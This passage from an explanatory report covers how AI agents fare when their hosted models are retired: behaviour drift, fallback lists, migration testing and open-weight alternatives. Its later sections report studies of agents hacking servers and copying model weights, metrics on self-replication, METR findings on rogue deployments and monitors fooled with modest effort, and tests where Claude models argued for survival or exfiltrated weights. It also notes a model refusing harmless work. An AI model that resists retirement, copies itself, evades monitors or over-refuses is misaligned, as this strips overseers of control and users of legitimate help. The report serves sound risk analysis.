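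The persona and memory files raised Gemma's score by 5.8 points but made no measurable difference to GLM's or DeepSeek's. An owner who had carefully tuned such files on one model could find that they have almost no effect on the next.

Kang and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou showed that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 behaved quite differently from one version to the next. The study compared versions of a model, not an agent with its own memory.

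A model can also take over in the middle of a conversation. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested every pairing of nine models, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One model handled all but the last turn, and another wrote the final answer. The researchers compared this answer with the one the second model gave when it handled the whole conversation. On a test of following instructions, the switch changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 points, and 18 of the 72 switches had a statistically significant effect.

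The pairing closest to one of Google's reroutes is Gemini 3 Flash Preview taking over from Gemini 2.5 Flash. It scored 1 point higher on following instructions and 1.5 points lower on answering questions, and neither difference was significant at the 95% level. Switching between models from the same company can have a larger effect, though. GPT-5 mini scored 5 points higher on following instructions when it took over from GPT-5.2 than when it worked alone.

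### Habits and goals in the old files

The new model reads what the old one wrote, which can affect how it works. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that shopped online, planned trips and searched the web over several sessions. Partway through, they swapped the model and gave the new one the full history, including the old model's reasoning.

The new models tended to copy the old ones. Qwen3.5-27B normally checks its budget more often than the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, but after inheriting the smaller model's history, it checked almost as rarely. It completed 23.7% of the remaining tasks with the full history and 29.9% with a summary, both worse than when it handled every session itself.

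A provider that retires a model usually recommends a more capable one, so agents will mostly move to better models but may not get the full benefit. The effect could be weaker for agents on hosted models, because providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't return the model's raw reasoning and the scaffold therefore can't pass it on. The experiment used only open-weight models for that reason.

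Swaps from the larger model to Qwen3.5-4B helped. Qwen3.5-4B completed 28.6% of the remaining tasks when given the full history, but only 14.7% when given a summary. The summary may have left out useful facts as well as the larger model's good habits.

Many agents keep short notes instead of a full history, and how good those notes are depends on the model that wrote them. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had two small models take notes on 48 invented histories and then answer 160 questions about each. Qwen2.5-7B answered 47.2% correctly from its own notes and 33.9% from notes by Llama-3.1-8B. Llama also did better with Qwen's notes (47.5%) than with its own (37.6%).

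Most of the errors came from facts that the note-taker had left out. Rewriting the notes in the new model's style didn't help, and no repair made without the original history brought a model back to 90% of its usual accuracy. Records in a fixed format, such as "project A, deadline, Friday", survived the swap almost perfectly. Both models are small and old, and newer ones probably take better notes. But a later model can't recover a fact missing from the notes unless the agent has also kept the original history.

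An agent's goal is usually written in its instructions. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) show in *Inherited Goal Drift* that a new model can follow its predecessor's example instead, even when the instructions stay the same. They ran a simulated trading agent with instructions to maximise profit, while messages from other people pushed it to invest in low-emission companies. Over 30 steps, an agent on GPT-4o-mini drifted away from profit. Newer models that started from scratch under the same pressure showed almost no drift.

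The researchers then had the newer models continue from where GPT-4o-mini had stopped. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further. The thinking versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered reliably, and GPT-5 mini did less well in some other versions of the test. Part of the drift came from models that invested new money correctly but didn't sell the shares GPT-4o-mini had bought. Even so, an agent that has strayed from its task might not return to it just because a better model takes over.

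### Refusals and new abilities

A new model may also refuse work that the old one did every day. Anthropic says Sonnet 5.5 declines requests in more categories than Sonnet 5. These categories include work that could help with hacking, biological harm or building competing AI models, and requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning in its answer. The model sometimes refuses harmless work too.

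Suppose an agent uses Sonnet 4.5 to check its company's own servers for security holes. On Sonnet 5.5, it would face real-time safeguards against hacking for the first time, and the model could decline the whole job. Anthropic has an access programme for legitimate security work, but somebody has to apply. On Anthropic's own API, a developer can also turn on a fallback that sends some declined requests, including those declined over hacking, to Sonnet 5, so an older model might end up doing the work.

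Refusals arrive as ordinary responses marked `refusal`. A scaffold that checks only for error codes would miss them, and the agent could keep running for months without doing its job.

The new model may also be better at the task. Google rerouted requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash in October 2026. According to Google, 3.8 Flash solves 90.8% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work on a computer's command line, compared with 81.6% for 3.7 Flash, so it fails half as often. On a banking customer-service test, the score rose from 30.9% to 38.1%. But the two models scored about the same on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

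An agent on 3.7 Flash got these improvements overnight, while its files, settings and permissions stayed the same. Its owner may have given it broad access to a server because the old model was too clumsy to do much with that access. Unless someone reviews those permissions, a forgotten agent can become more capable, and more dangerous if something goes wrong.

### Is it the same agent?

The agent keeps its memory files, instructions, accounts and written goals when the model changes. It may lose the old model's judgement and tendency to refuse certain requests, because those came from the old model's weights. An owner who has fine-tuned a Gemini model on their own data can't transfer that tuning to a new version. Google says they have to tune the new model again.

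One view is that the agent has survived with a new part, just as a company that replaces its manager is still the same company and still owes the same debts. Where requests are stateless, as Codex's are, even an agent that never changes models relies on its files to connect one step to the next. People outside still see the same name, email address and unfinished jobs.

The other view is that the newer model is a different agent that has the old one's files. The old weights produced all of the old agent's decisions, and Kang and colleagues found that the same files can lead to different decisions on another model. The organisers of the AI Village seem to take this view, since they added a new agent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview instead of moving the old agent to that model.

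Kang and colleagues suggest that an agent keeps its identity if its behaviour differs no more after a model change than it does between two runs of the same model. By that test, their office assistant remains the same agent when it moves from GLM to DeepSeek, but not when it moves from Gemma to GLM.

The test helps an owner judge whether a swap is safe, but it is a poor definition of identity. With enough runs, it would detect any real difference in behaviour, however small, so the answer depends partly on the number of runs. An agent that became slightly better at following rules would also count as a different agent, which few owners would accept. The researchers measured only how well the agent followed rules, so an agent could pass while changing in every other way.

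For someone who was counting on retirement to end the agent, it makes little practical difference which of these views is right. Even if the old agent ended on the retirement date and a different one took its place, the replacement had the same passwords and could act on the next request. Either way, the agent's emails and payments continue to go out.

The distinction matters more when the old model was the problem. Suppose an agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash often deleted the wrong customer records because its model misread them. A newer model might read them correctly, so the change could end the harm even though the agent kept running. But if the agent had saved the mistake in its notes as an instruction, the new model might follow it. Safety tests on the old model wouldn't show which had happened, and with no one supervising the agent, nobody would run new ones.

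## Can an agent see the date coming and change models in time?

When Google reroutes an agent's requests, it also chooses the new model. Anthropic and OpenAI leave that choice to the customer, so an agent on one of their models needs to switch before the retirement date or have code that handles the retirement afterwards. The provider usually announces the date beforehand. The agent on Claude Opus 4.5, for example, has 60 days to read Anthropic's announcement and act on it while its model still works.

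An agent can't change models in time if it loses access to its current model without warning. *Exo* (2026), a paper about agents that edit their own scaffolds while they work, explains that "An agent cannot repair itself if it cannot execute." If the agent's account runs out of credit overnight, for example, the next request fails, and the agent can't ask its model what to do.

### Dates that software can read

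An agent can find its model's retirement date without browsing the web. OpenAI's *List models* describes a request that returns every available model, each with an optional `shutdown_date`. The field stays empty until OpenAI announces a shutdown. An agent can send this request with the same key it uses for its ordinary work.

Other providers publish similar fields. The Anthropic row comes from Anthropic's *List Models*.

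| Platform | Field | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | `shutdown_date` | The shutdown date, if announced |
| Anthropic | `lifecycle`, `deprecated_at`, `retires_at` | The model's stage, when Anthropic deprecated it, and its scheduled retirement date |
| Microsoft Foundry | `lifecycleStatus`, `deprecation.inference` | The model's stage and its retirement date |
| Amazon Bedrock | `modelLifecycle` | The model's stage (AWS puts the end date on the model card) |
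| Gemini API | `ModelStatus` | The stage and retirement time, for some models |

A program has to read these fields differently on each platform. Suppose a model's retirement date was 22 January and it is now 25 January. On Microsoft's platform, the model is gone, even if the status field hasn't been updated. On Anthropic's, a past date on a deprecated model means only that the retirement is overdue, and the program should check `lifecycle` instead. A program that applied Anthropic's rule on Microsoft's platform could keep relying on a model that is no longer available.

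Google's fields are the least complete. Google introduced them in January 2026 for some Gemini models and doesn't support them on its cloud platform. In the forum thread *Gemini Models API Returns Deprecated/Retired Models*, a developer found Gemini 2.0 Flash and other apparently withdrawn models still on Google's list. An agent that checked only whether its model was on the list could wrongly conclude that the model still worked.

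These fields help only if somebody has written code to request them. Kim suggests that providers also put a warning in their ordinary API responses, where it would reach the running program instead of an inbox.

People often don't act on the dates in time. Kim estimates from code changes on GitHub that 82% of migrations away from retired models came after the shutdown. The median was 39 days late. Not all of the late programs had broken, since 45% of the late changes looked like planned work and didn't mention a failure. Projects that had been through an earlier retirement were no more likely to be on time for the next one. These figures cover only programs that somebody eventually updated.

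### What a change of model takes

An agent that knows the date still needs several things that usually belong to its owner.

| Requirement | Who normally has it | What happens if the owner is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the date | The account holder, who gets the email | Nobody reads the email, so the software has to check for itself |
| Permission to change the model setting | The owner or the developers | The agent keeps whatever access it already had |
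| A key that works with the new model | The account holder | The old key usually works for another model from the same provider, but nobody can open an account elsewhere |
| Money at the new price | Whoever pays the bill | Payments continue until the card expires or the credit runs out |
| A test that the change worked | The developers | Nobody checks the results, unless the owner left a test behind |

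Many agents probably lack the permission to change models. Developers usually write the model ID directly into the source code, so the agent needs to be able to edit its own program and restart it. A coding agent may well have that access, but an agent that sorts invoices has little need for it. Editing is also risky. *Exo* describes how an agent's changes to its scaffold can erase its memory and its record of past work, and proposes ways to protect them. An agent that broke its scaffold in December would stop weeks earlier than if it had done nothing.

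The key is less of an obstacle. Among migrations in Kim's sample that named a new model, only 8% moved to a different provider, so the old account would have been enough for most of them.

Price can be a problem even when the provider recommends the replacement. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers customer-service questions. Anthropic's recommended successor, Claude Haiku 4.5, was in a higher price tier and was available in only one of the four non-US regions Verint needed. Verint chose Qwen3-32B for most of the work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite where customers needed to process files. It had already ruled out many other models over privacy, licensing, bias or hosting costs. An agent could compare prices and regions by itself, but someone would have to authorize it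 to decide which legal risks the company should accept.

A higher price also shortens the life of an agent on prepaid credit. An agent with $120 left that spends $1 a day can run for 120 days, or 60 if the new model costs twice as much for the same work. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes a design that avoids this limit by having the agent earn enough to pay for its own model, storage and other services. The design also requires the agent to change its own code when its circumstances change, which would include losing a model.

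### Can a model do the migration?

Current coding agents can change a model ID, and providers encourage customers to use them this way. OpenAI advises developers to ask Codex to migrate their project to the recommended replacement. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a command for this, `/claude-api migrate`. According to Anthropic's *La competenza Claude API adesso è su CodeRabbit, JetBrains, Resolve AI*, it updates model names, prompts and the settings that control the model's effort.

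OpenAI also writes migration guides for the coding agent to follow. One of them, *Upgrading to GPT-5.6 Sol*, covers moving other agents to a new model, so one AI system migrating another is already a normal use. But the guide applies when a user asks for the change, so an unsupervised agent would need a standing instruction to start the work.

Some of OpenAI's advice also assumes that a person will be available to respond. The guide *Upgrading to GPT-5.5* tells a coding agent to leave alone any old model IDs that somebody may have pinned on purpose, including those in cheap fallback paths, and to list them for the user to confirm. If nobody replied, an agent following this guide could update its main model but keep old models in its fallback list.

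AI assistants already take part in many real migrations. In Kim's study, 43% of the code changes were labeled as co-authored by an AI coding assistant. The labels don't show who noticed the retirement or asked for the change, and Kim draws no conclusion from the figure.

Most of these migrations are small. For programs that only send prompts, the median change touched two files and added six lines. For agents and other programs with tools, it touched five files and added 63 lines. Programs built on models that developers had fine-tuned needed far more work, with a median of 693 added lines.

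*SWE Refactor Bench* (2026) tested coding agents on moving 20 whole software projects to different tools or programming languages. In 340 runs, the agent carried out the migration instead of copying the old code. Of these runs, 58% passed at least 99% of a fixed set of checks, but only 26% passed all of them. Changing models is much easier, and models have improved since the benchmark came out in August. But an agent that gets 99% of its own migration right could still stop working because it missed one setting.

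### Testing the replacement

A repaired program can run without errors and still give wrong answers. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this with 73 small programs that had to cope with documented changes in Python, Node.js and SQLite. They checked possible repairs against tests hidden from the models.

A check on typical inputs let through 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, based on the release notes for the change, cut that to 6.5%. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, also wrote up to three test inputs from the release notes and the program's visible requirements. Its tests let through 7%, so a model can write these inputs almost as well as the researchers did.

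The results were worse when GPT-5.6 Luna wrote whole programs instead of choosing from a menu of repairs. Luna made few mistakes, but testing with the unusual input still missed 48% of the wrong programs that had run cleanly. A change of language model may be harder to test than a software upgrade, since no release note lists every way the new model will behave differently.

OpenAI recommends sending the same requests to the old and new models before switching, and comparing their answers, speed and cost. This works only during the notice period, because afterwards the old model can't answer. An agent that may miss the deadline could save some of the old model's answers in advance to compare later.

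The agent would still need a reliable way to grade the new answers. Casey and colleagues used an AI model to grade the answers of possible replacements, and compared its grades with those of three people. On Verint's own test questions, the AI grader accepted about 90% of the correct answers but also about 38% of the wrong ones. On a public set of questions, it accepted only 10% of the wrong answers. The samples were small, so these figures are uncertain, but an agent that relied on such a grader alone might approve a poor replacement.

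Verint had people mark 146 answers and used the results to correct for the AI grader's mistakes. The marking is needed only once for each set of questions, so an owner could do it while building an agent and leave the results for the agent to use whenever it changes models.

A testing procedure also saves time. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio needed a couple of months for its first migration, which would use up all of Anthropic's 60 days' notice. With a fixed set of tests and a guide to rewriting prompts, the company needed a couple of weeks.

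An agent can sometimes judge its own changes sensibly. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes one that tests edits to itself overnight and keeps them only if the results are clear. One night an edit produced a small improvement, but the improvement disappeared on held-out tasks, so the agent withdrew the edit. Only the largest version, with 27 billion parameters, ever kept an edit, although the smaller ones had at most one night to try.

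An agent whose model is being retired can't simply follow that rule. When the tests are unclear, the cautious choice is to keep the old version, but that version won't be available after the retirement date, so the agent would have to accept the best replacement it had found.

### Software that already switches models

Much of this work is unnecessary if the scaffold has a fallback list. Developers usually add these lists to handle outages and usage limits, but they can also keep an agent running after its model is retired.

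*Agents of Chaos* used OpenClaw as its scaffold, which tries the next model on its list when it gets a 404 error for a missing model. OpenClaw's *Model failover* explains that the backup answers only the current turn. The next turn starts with the first choice again, so an agent whose main model has retired would get a 404 at the start of every turn and then switch to the backup. OpenClaw announces the switch once in a private chat and not at all in group chats.

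OpenClaw doesn't use the list if somebody has picked a particular model for a conversation. If that model fails, OpenClaw reports the failure instead of trying another. The same is true for an agent with its own model setting, unless the owner has also given that agent its own list.

If one company fails to serve the requested model, OpenRouter by default tries another company that hosts the same model. This could help when Anthropic has retired a model that Amazon still offers. OpenRouter switches to a different model only if the user has listed one. According to OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks*, the user pays the price of whichever model responds.

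LiteLLM, another program for calling many companies' models, retries a failed call a set number of times, then tries a list of other models in order. Each model on the list can have its own API key. Some models attach encrypted reasoning to their replies, which a different provider can't decrypt. LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* says that LiteLLM removes this reasoning when it switches providers, and the new model reasons afresh. This prevents one error that could otherwise stop an agent after a switch.

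Only 3% of the migrations in Kim's study were in code that already used a layer like this. About 70% of those were late, roughly the same share as among the rest. Kim concludes that the layer makes the repair smaller but doesn't get it done on time. The study may miss the best cases, though, because a project whose backup took over smoothly might never have recorded a change.

### How long a fixed list lasts

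An agent with a fallback list can run until the last model on the list retires:

**end date = the latest retirement date on the list**

Suppose an agent's list contains three models whose providers have announced their retirement dates.

| Model | Retirement date | Days left on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11 December 2026 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 January 2027 | 48 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1 April 2027 | 117 |

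The agent would have six days with GPT-5 alone and 117 with all three models, assuming it can work with each of them. The order of the list affects which model the agent uses on a given day, but not the end date.

The agent also needs working keys for both OpenAI and Anthropic. It can use each model until the model is retired or the key stops working, whichever comes first. If the OpenAI key expires on 31 December, the agent can't use GPT-5.1 after that day, and its last usable model is Claude Opus 4.5. The agent then stops running on 22 January, after 48 days instead of 117.

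A backup model doesn't keep an agent running longer if it retires before the main model. One example in OpenRouter's documentation uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main model and Claude Opus 4.1 as the backup. Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 on its own platforms in August 2026 and Sonnet 4.5 in November. Anyone who copied the example and relied on Anthropic to serve both models would have gained no time from the backup.

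Adding a new model helps much more. Anthropic won't retire Claude Fable 5.2 before November 2027, so adding it to the list would raise the agent's minimum from 117 days to 339.

Backups can also fail because the agent hasn't used them. A backup normally receives no requests until the main model fails, so AWS's 15-day inactivity rule could cut off access to it. Anthropic keeps a deprecated model open only to organisations that already have access, so an organisation that has never used its backup might find it closed. Sending each backup a short test request every week would keep it in use and show whether it had been retired. The Gemini customer whose two backups had been unavailable for 17 days would have found out within a week.

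### Lists that renew themselves

A list has no fixed end if something keeps adding new models to it. The simplest way to do this is to use an alias that moves to each new release, such as OpenRouter's `~anthropic/claude-sonnet-latest`. A program can also change LiteLLM's fallback list with a web request while LiteLLM is running, but somebody must already have set up the new models there. An agent with permission to do this could add a newer model whenever the last retirement date on its list was less than 60 days away.

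The agent doesn't even need a working model to renew its list, because ordinary code can read the providers' fields. Anthropic's list puts the newest models first and gives each one's `line`, such as Opus or Sonnet. A scaffold could use it like this on 22 January:

1. It requests `claude-opus-4-5-20251101` and gets a 404 error.
2. It asks Anthropic for the list of active models and takes the first one in the Opus line.
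3. It saves that model's ID in its settings and sends the request again.

In early December this would select Claude Opus 5.5, which is also Anthropic's recommended replacement. The code could be very short, and it would work even if the agent had missed the whole notice period. The weak point is the last step, because if the new model rejects one of the old settings, the agent still has no model to work out what is wrong.

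Few of the projects in Kim's study seem to have prepared for the next retirement. In 93% of migrations, the developers just replaced one model ID with another, which gives the program a new end date.

An agent that can update its list of models still needs a valid key, a funded account and a running server, but how long it can run no longer depends on when any particular model is retired.

### Agents that miss the notice

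An agent can read a retirement notice only when it runs. Suppose an agent runs four times a year, on the 15th of February, May, August and November. On 15 November 2026, it checks Anthropic's list and finds that its model, Claude Opus 4.5, is active with no retirement date. Anthropic announces the retirement eight days later. By the agent's next run, on 15 February 2027, the model has been retired for 24 days.

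Gaps between runs as long as Anthropic's minimum notice seem to be common, judging by the Arrakis figures on dormant agents. Some of those agents may never run again. For the others, a list of fallback models or code that looks for a new model after an error is more useful than the retirement date, because either one works when the agent next runs.

A separate program could check the date every day while the agent is dormant. But if it only emails the owner, it has the same problem as the provider's own notices.

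## Which agents does a retirement schedule not reach?

An agent that runs its own copy of a model doesn't face a retirement date, while one that switches between hosted models always has another ahead of it. Retirement closes the hosted service, but the model's weights are files that still work for anyone who has them. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but can still run it for some customers because it kept the weights.

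A retirement can therefore end an agent only if somebody else runs its model:

| Where the model runs | Can a retirement end access? | What else could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on the agent's own or rented machine | No | An unpaid bill, broken hardware, or someone turning the machine off |
| Open-weight model on another company's service | Yes, though other companies may offer the same model | The same problems with keys and payments as any hosted model |
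| Copied proprietary weights on a machine the developer doesn't control | No | The same as for an open-weight model, or the developer tracing the copy |

### Open-weight models on the agent's own machine

In July 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a test of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on their own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's API. CAISI's copy would therefore still work if Z.ai stopped offering the model.

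A retirement schedule does not affect an agent that runs on a downloaded copy of a model. Hugging Face could take the file down, but that would only stop new downloads. The model also stays the same, so the agent never has to switch to a replacement that rejects its old settings.

The agent can still stop for other reasons, which don't depend on how old the model is. If it runs on a rented machine, the rental company will eventually shut the machine down when the bills go unpaid. If its owner bought the machine, the agent could run until a part fails or somebody unplugs the machine.

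### Open-weight models on somebody else's service

Many agents use open-weight models through a company that runs them, because that is cheaper and easier than renting chips. These agents don't hold the weights, and the company can withdraw the model at any time.

DigitalOcean typically supports only the two or three most recent stable versions of a model. On 3 April 2026 it withdrew two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo. It recommended replacing Mistral NeMo with `gpt-oss-20b`, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Four weeks later, Snowflake withdrew `gpt-oss-20b` and the larger `gpt-oss-120b` from its own service.

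Snowflake dropped `gpt-oss-120b` less than nine months after OpenAI released it in August 2025. Every Claude model that Anthropic has withdrawn or scheduled for withdrawal in 2026 lasted at least a year on Anthropic's platform. An owner who chose this open-weight model to avoid retirements, but ran it on Snowflake, would have been worse off than with one of those Claude models.

The owner would have had an easier repair, though, because any company with enough chips can offer `gpt-oss-120b`, and the owner can also download it. The agent needs a new web address and key, but its prompts and memory files should work much as before because the weights are the same. OpenRouter can switch hosts automatically. Without automatic switching, an unsupervised agent on a single host gets the same errors as one whose proprietary model has retired.

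### Copied proprietary weights

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the weights of their main models, but a stolen copy would keep working after the retirement date. Because Anthropic has promised to preserve its old models, a Claude model could still be stolen after it is retired.

An agent that calls Claude over the internet is poorly placed to copy its model's weights. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) points out that a language model normally can't read its own weights, and can copy them only if it runs as an agent with access to the computer where they are stored. An agent on a hosted Claude model has no such access, so it would have to break into the provider's systems first.

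In *RepliBench*, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2025) divided self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting the weights out, installing them on new machines, and keeping them running there long-term. They tested five leading models on 86 tasks and found no credible threat at the time, although the models succeeded at many components of self-replication. Getting the weights is probably the hardest part for an agent on a hosted proprietary model, whereas an agent on an open-weight model may only need to download them.

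Another possibility is to train a new model on the old one's answers. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest models available. Training took billions of tokens and days of computing, and the new model learned only part of what the old one knew. Hintze concludes that a large model can't yet reproduce itself this way at a realistic cost.

A coming retirement could give a model a reason to try to copy its weights out. Anthropic reports that in fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario left it none, it sometimes acted in ways Anthropic calls concerning. Other researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then took an apparent opportunity to copy its weights out in 35–80% of trials.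 These were staged tests, and no weights left the company.

### Agents that find their own computing power

In 2024 METR described a threat it called rogue replication, in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. Retirement dates offer little protection against such agents if they run models on the computers they acquire. But an agent can acquire a thousand servers and still depend on a hosted model. If every copy of its scaffold requests `claude-opus-4-5-20251101`, all the copies will start getting errors when that model is retired on 22 January.

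For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined whether the conditions existed for agents inside AI companies to start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they use and monitor these models.

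METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it robust against determined attempts to shut it down or hidden a large one from an active investigation. It expected rogue deployments to become much more robust within months, so its reassuring findings about early 2026 may already be out of date.

Retiring a model for customers wouldn't stop agents deployed inside the company that hosts it, because the weights would still be on the company's machines. The company would have to find those agents and stop them.

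METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives some evidence on how hard that would be. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, the closest equivalent to a model's written reasoning. METR also found that agents often deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish hard tasks, but it knew of none that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power outside artificial tests.

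The companies took part voluntarily, and any of them could have left without public notice before approving the release of its private information. METR held back some unflattering claims that it considered weakly supported and not very relevant. It nevertheless stands by its conclusions.

### Can an agent install a model for itself?

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested whether agents could set up working copies of a model on other machines. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) prompted each agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a model there. The agent also had to copy the scaffold to the server. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

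Agents running on open-weight models copied their own weights. Agents running on Claude and GPT models couldn't copy theirs because the weights were on Anthropic's and OpenAI's servers, so the researchers had these agents install the open-weight Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead.

| Model running the agent | Model it installed | Runs without a refusal | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Itself | 25 | 0 |
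| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 48 | 16 (33%) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 12 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 29 (81%) |

These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused 46 times, so it succeeded in only 15% of all its runs. Claude Opus 4.6 refused four times and succeeded in about 73% of all its runs.

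Success rose quickly from one generation to the next. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, nine months after Opus 4. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since the study, which would probably do better.

The copies could also make further copies. In one test, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a rented machine in Canada. It installed itself on a machine in the United States, and that copy installed another in Finland, which installed a third in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers ended the test.

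The break-ins are the least relevant part of the study for an agent facing retirement, because an agent with access to its owner's cloud account could rent a suitable machine. The more useful figure is how often the agents got a model running once they had full control of a machine. Opus 4.6 did so in 29 of 35 cases (83%), and Qwen3.6-27B in 16 of 28 (57%). In some runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face without any suggestion from the researchers. So an agent on a hosted model doesn't need to have an open-weight model stored already.

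Suppose an agent on Claude Opus 4.6 installs Qwen on a rented server and gives it the same instructions, memory and passwords. When Anthropic retires Opus 4.6, the original agent loses its model and the one on Qwen keeps running. The original agent has in effect chosen its successor, as Google does when it reroutes requests, but this successor has no retirement date.

### Objections to the experiment

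Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes two experts who thought the result sounded more dramatic than it was. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said the agents had carried out "fairly standard cybersecurity intrusion tasks" and was more worried about criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, of HIM Business School, compared the system to a computer worm "with a planner attached", but considered the rapid improvement new.

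The agents had also been told to replicate, so Air and colleagues measured only whether they could. The researchers note that the UK's AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests. An agent might never try to outlast its model unless someone asks it to.

Another criticism is that the targets were poorly defended. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compares the test environments to "soft jelly" and says the results might look much less alarming in a company with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues accept that their targets lacked the defences of real systems. They also gave the agents the target's address. Outside the laboratory, finding a vulnerable server with the right chips would probably be the main obstacle, since few servers on the public internet have those chips.

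Watkins and Hintze both doubt that a large model could spread unnoticed. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B takes up about 119 gigabytes, and the most capable models are far larger. A transfer that size would stand out on an ordinary office network. Air and colleagues reply that servers built for AI routinely move files that large. Each copy in their experiment took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies typically take about 10 days to detect an intrusion.

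These objections are strong against the idea of an AI spreading secretly across the internet, but much weaker against an agent that moves once, to a machine rented openly on its owner's account. Such an agent needs no vulnerable server, and a large download to a rented AI machine is normal.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* that the risk an agent poses depends on its environment and what it is trying to do, as well as its ability to make copies. In one of their tests, an agent had to keep an online service fast as traffic rose, and could start more copies of the service. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B each made copies in all ten of their trials. Claude made 20 in total and never more than the task required, while Qwen made 66 and exceeded the requirement every time.

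More than half of the 21 models in the study tended to make too many copies under pressure. But Claude's copies can't have included its weights, because Anthropic doesn't release them. When Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 in June 2026, every copy of an agent that depended on it would have lost its model at the same time.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

An agent that moves from the best hosted model to an open-weight one usually gets a less capable model. Estimates of the gap range from about three months to nine:

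- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind the best proprietary models in December 2026. Amazon's open-weight Ergo was 177 days behind.
- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of four months overall in May 2026, and six to seven months for cybersecurity in October.
- CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older.
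- Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap for Chinese models could grow to nine months. It cites tighter export controls and stronger defences against training on the answers of proprietary models.

Even nine months is shorter than the life of most hosted models, so an open-weight model has usually caught up with a hosted model by the time the provider retires it. The next table uses scores from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

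| Hosted model | Score | Retirement date | Open-weight model | Score | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 147.2 | 30 November 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | January 2026 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 11 December 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | April 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 22 January 2027 | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | April 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 | 137.6 | 14 January 2027 | `gpt-oss-120b` | 140.8 | August 2025 |

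The differences are mostly within the margin of error, so it is safer to call each pair roughly equal. An agent on Claude Opus 4.5 could have moved to Kimi K2.6 nine months before Opus 4.5's retirement without an obvious drop in overall ability, but it would have missed the improvement available from a newer Claude model.

A model that scores well on one test may still be weak at the work an agent does. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a set of difficult science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 95.5%. But at rewriting whole programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. An agent that answers customers' questions might work almost as well after a switch from GPT-5.5 to GLM-5.2, while a coding agent could start failing at much of its work.

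### What the hardware costs

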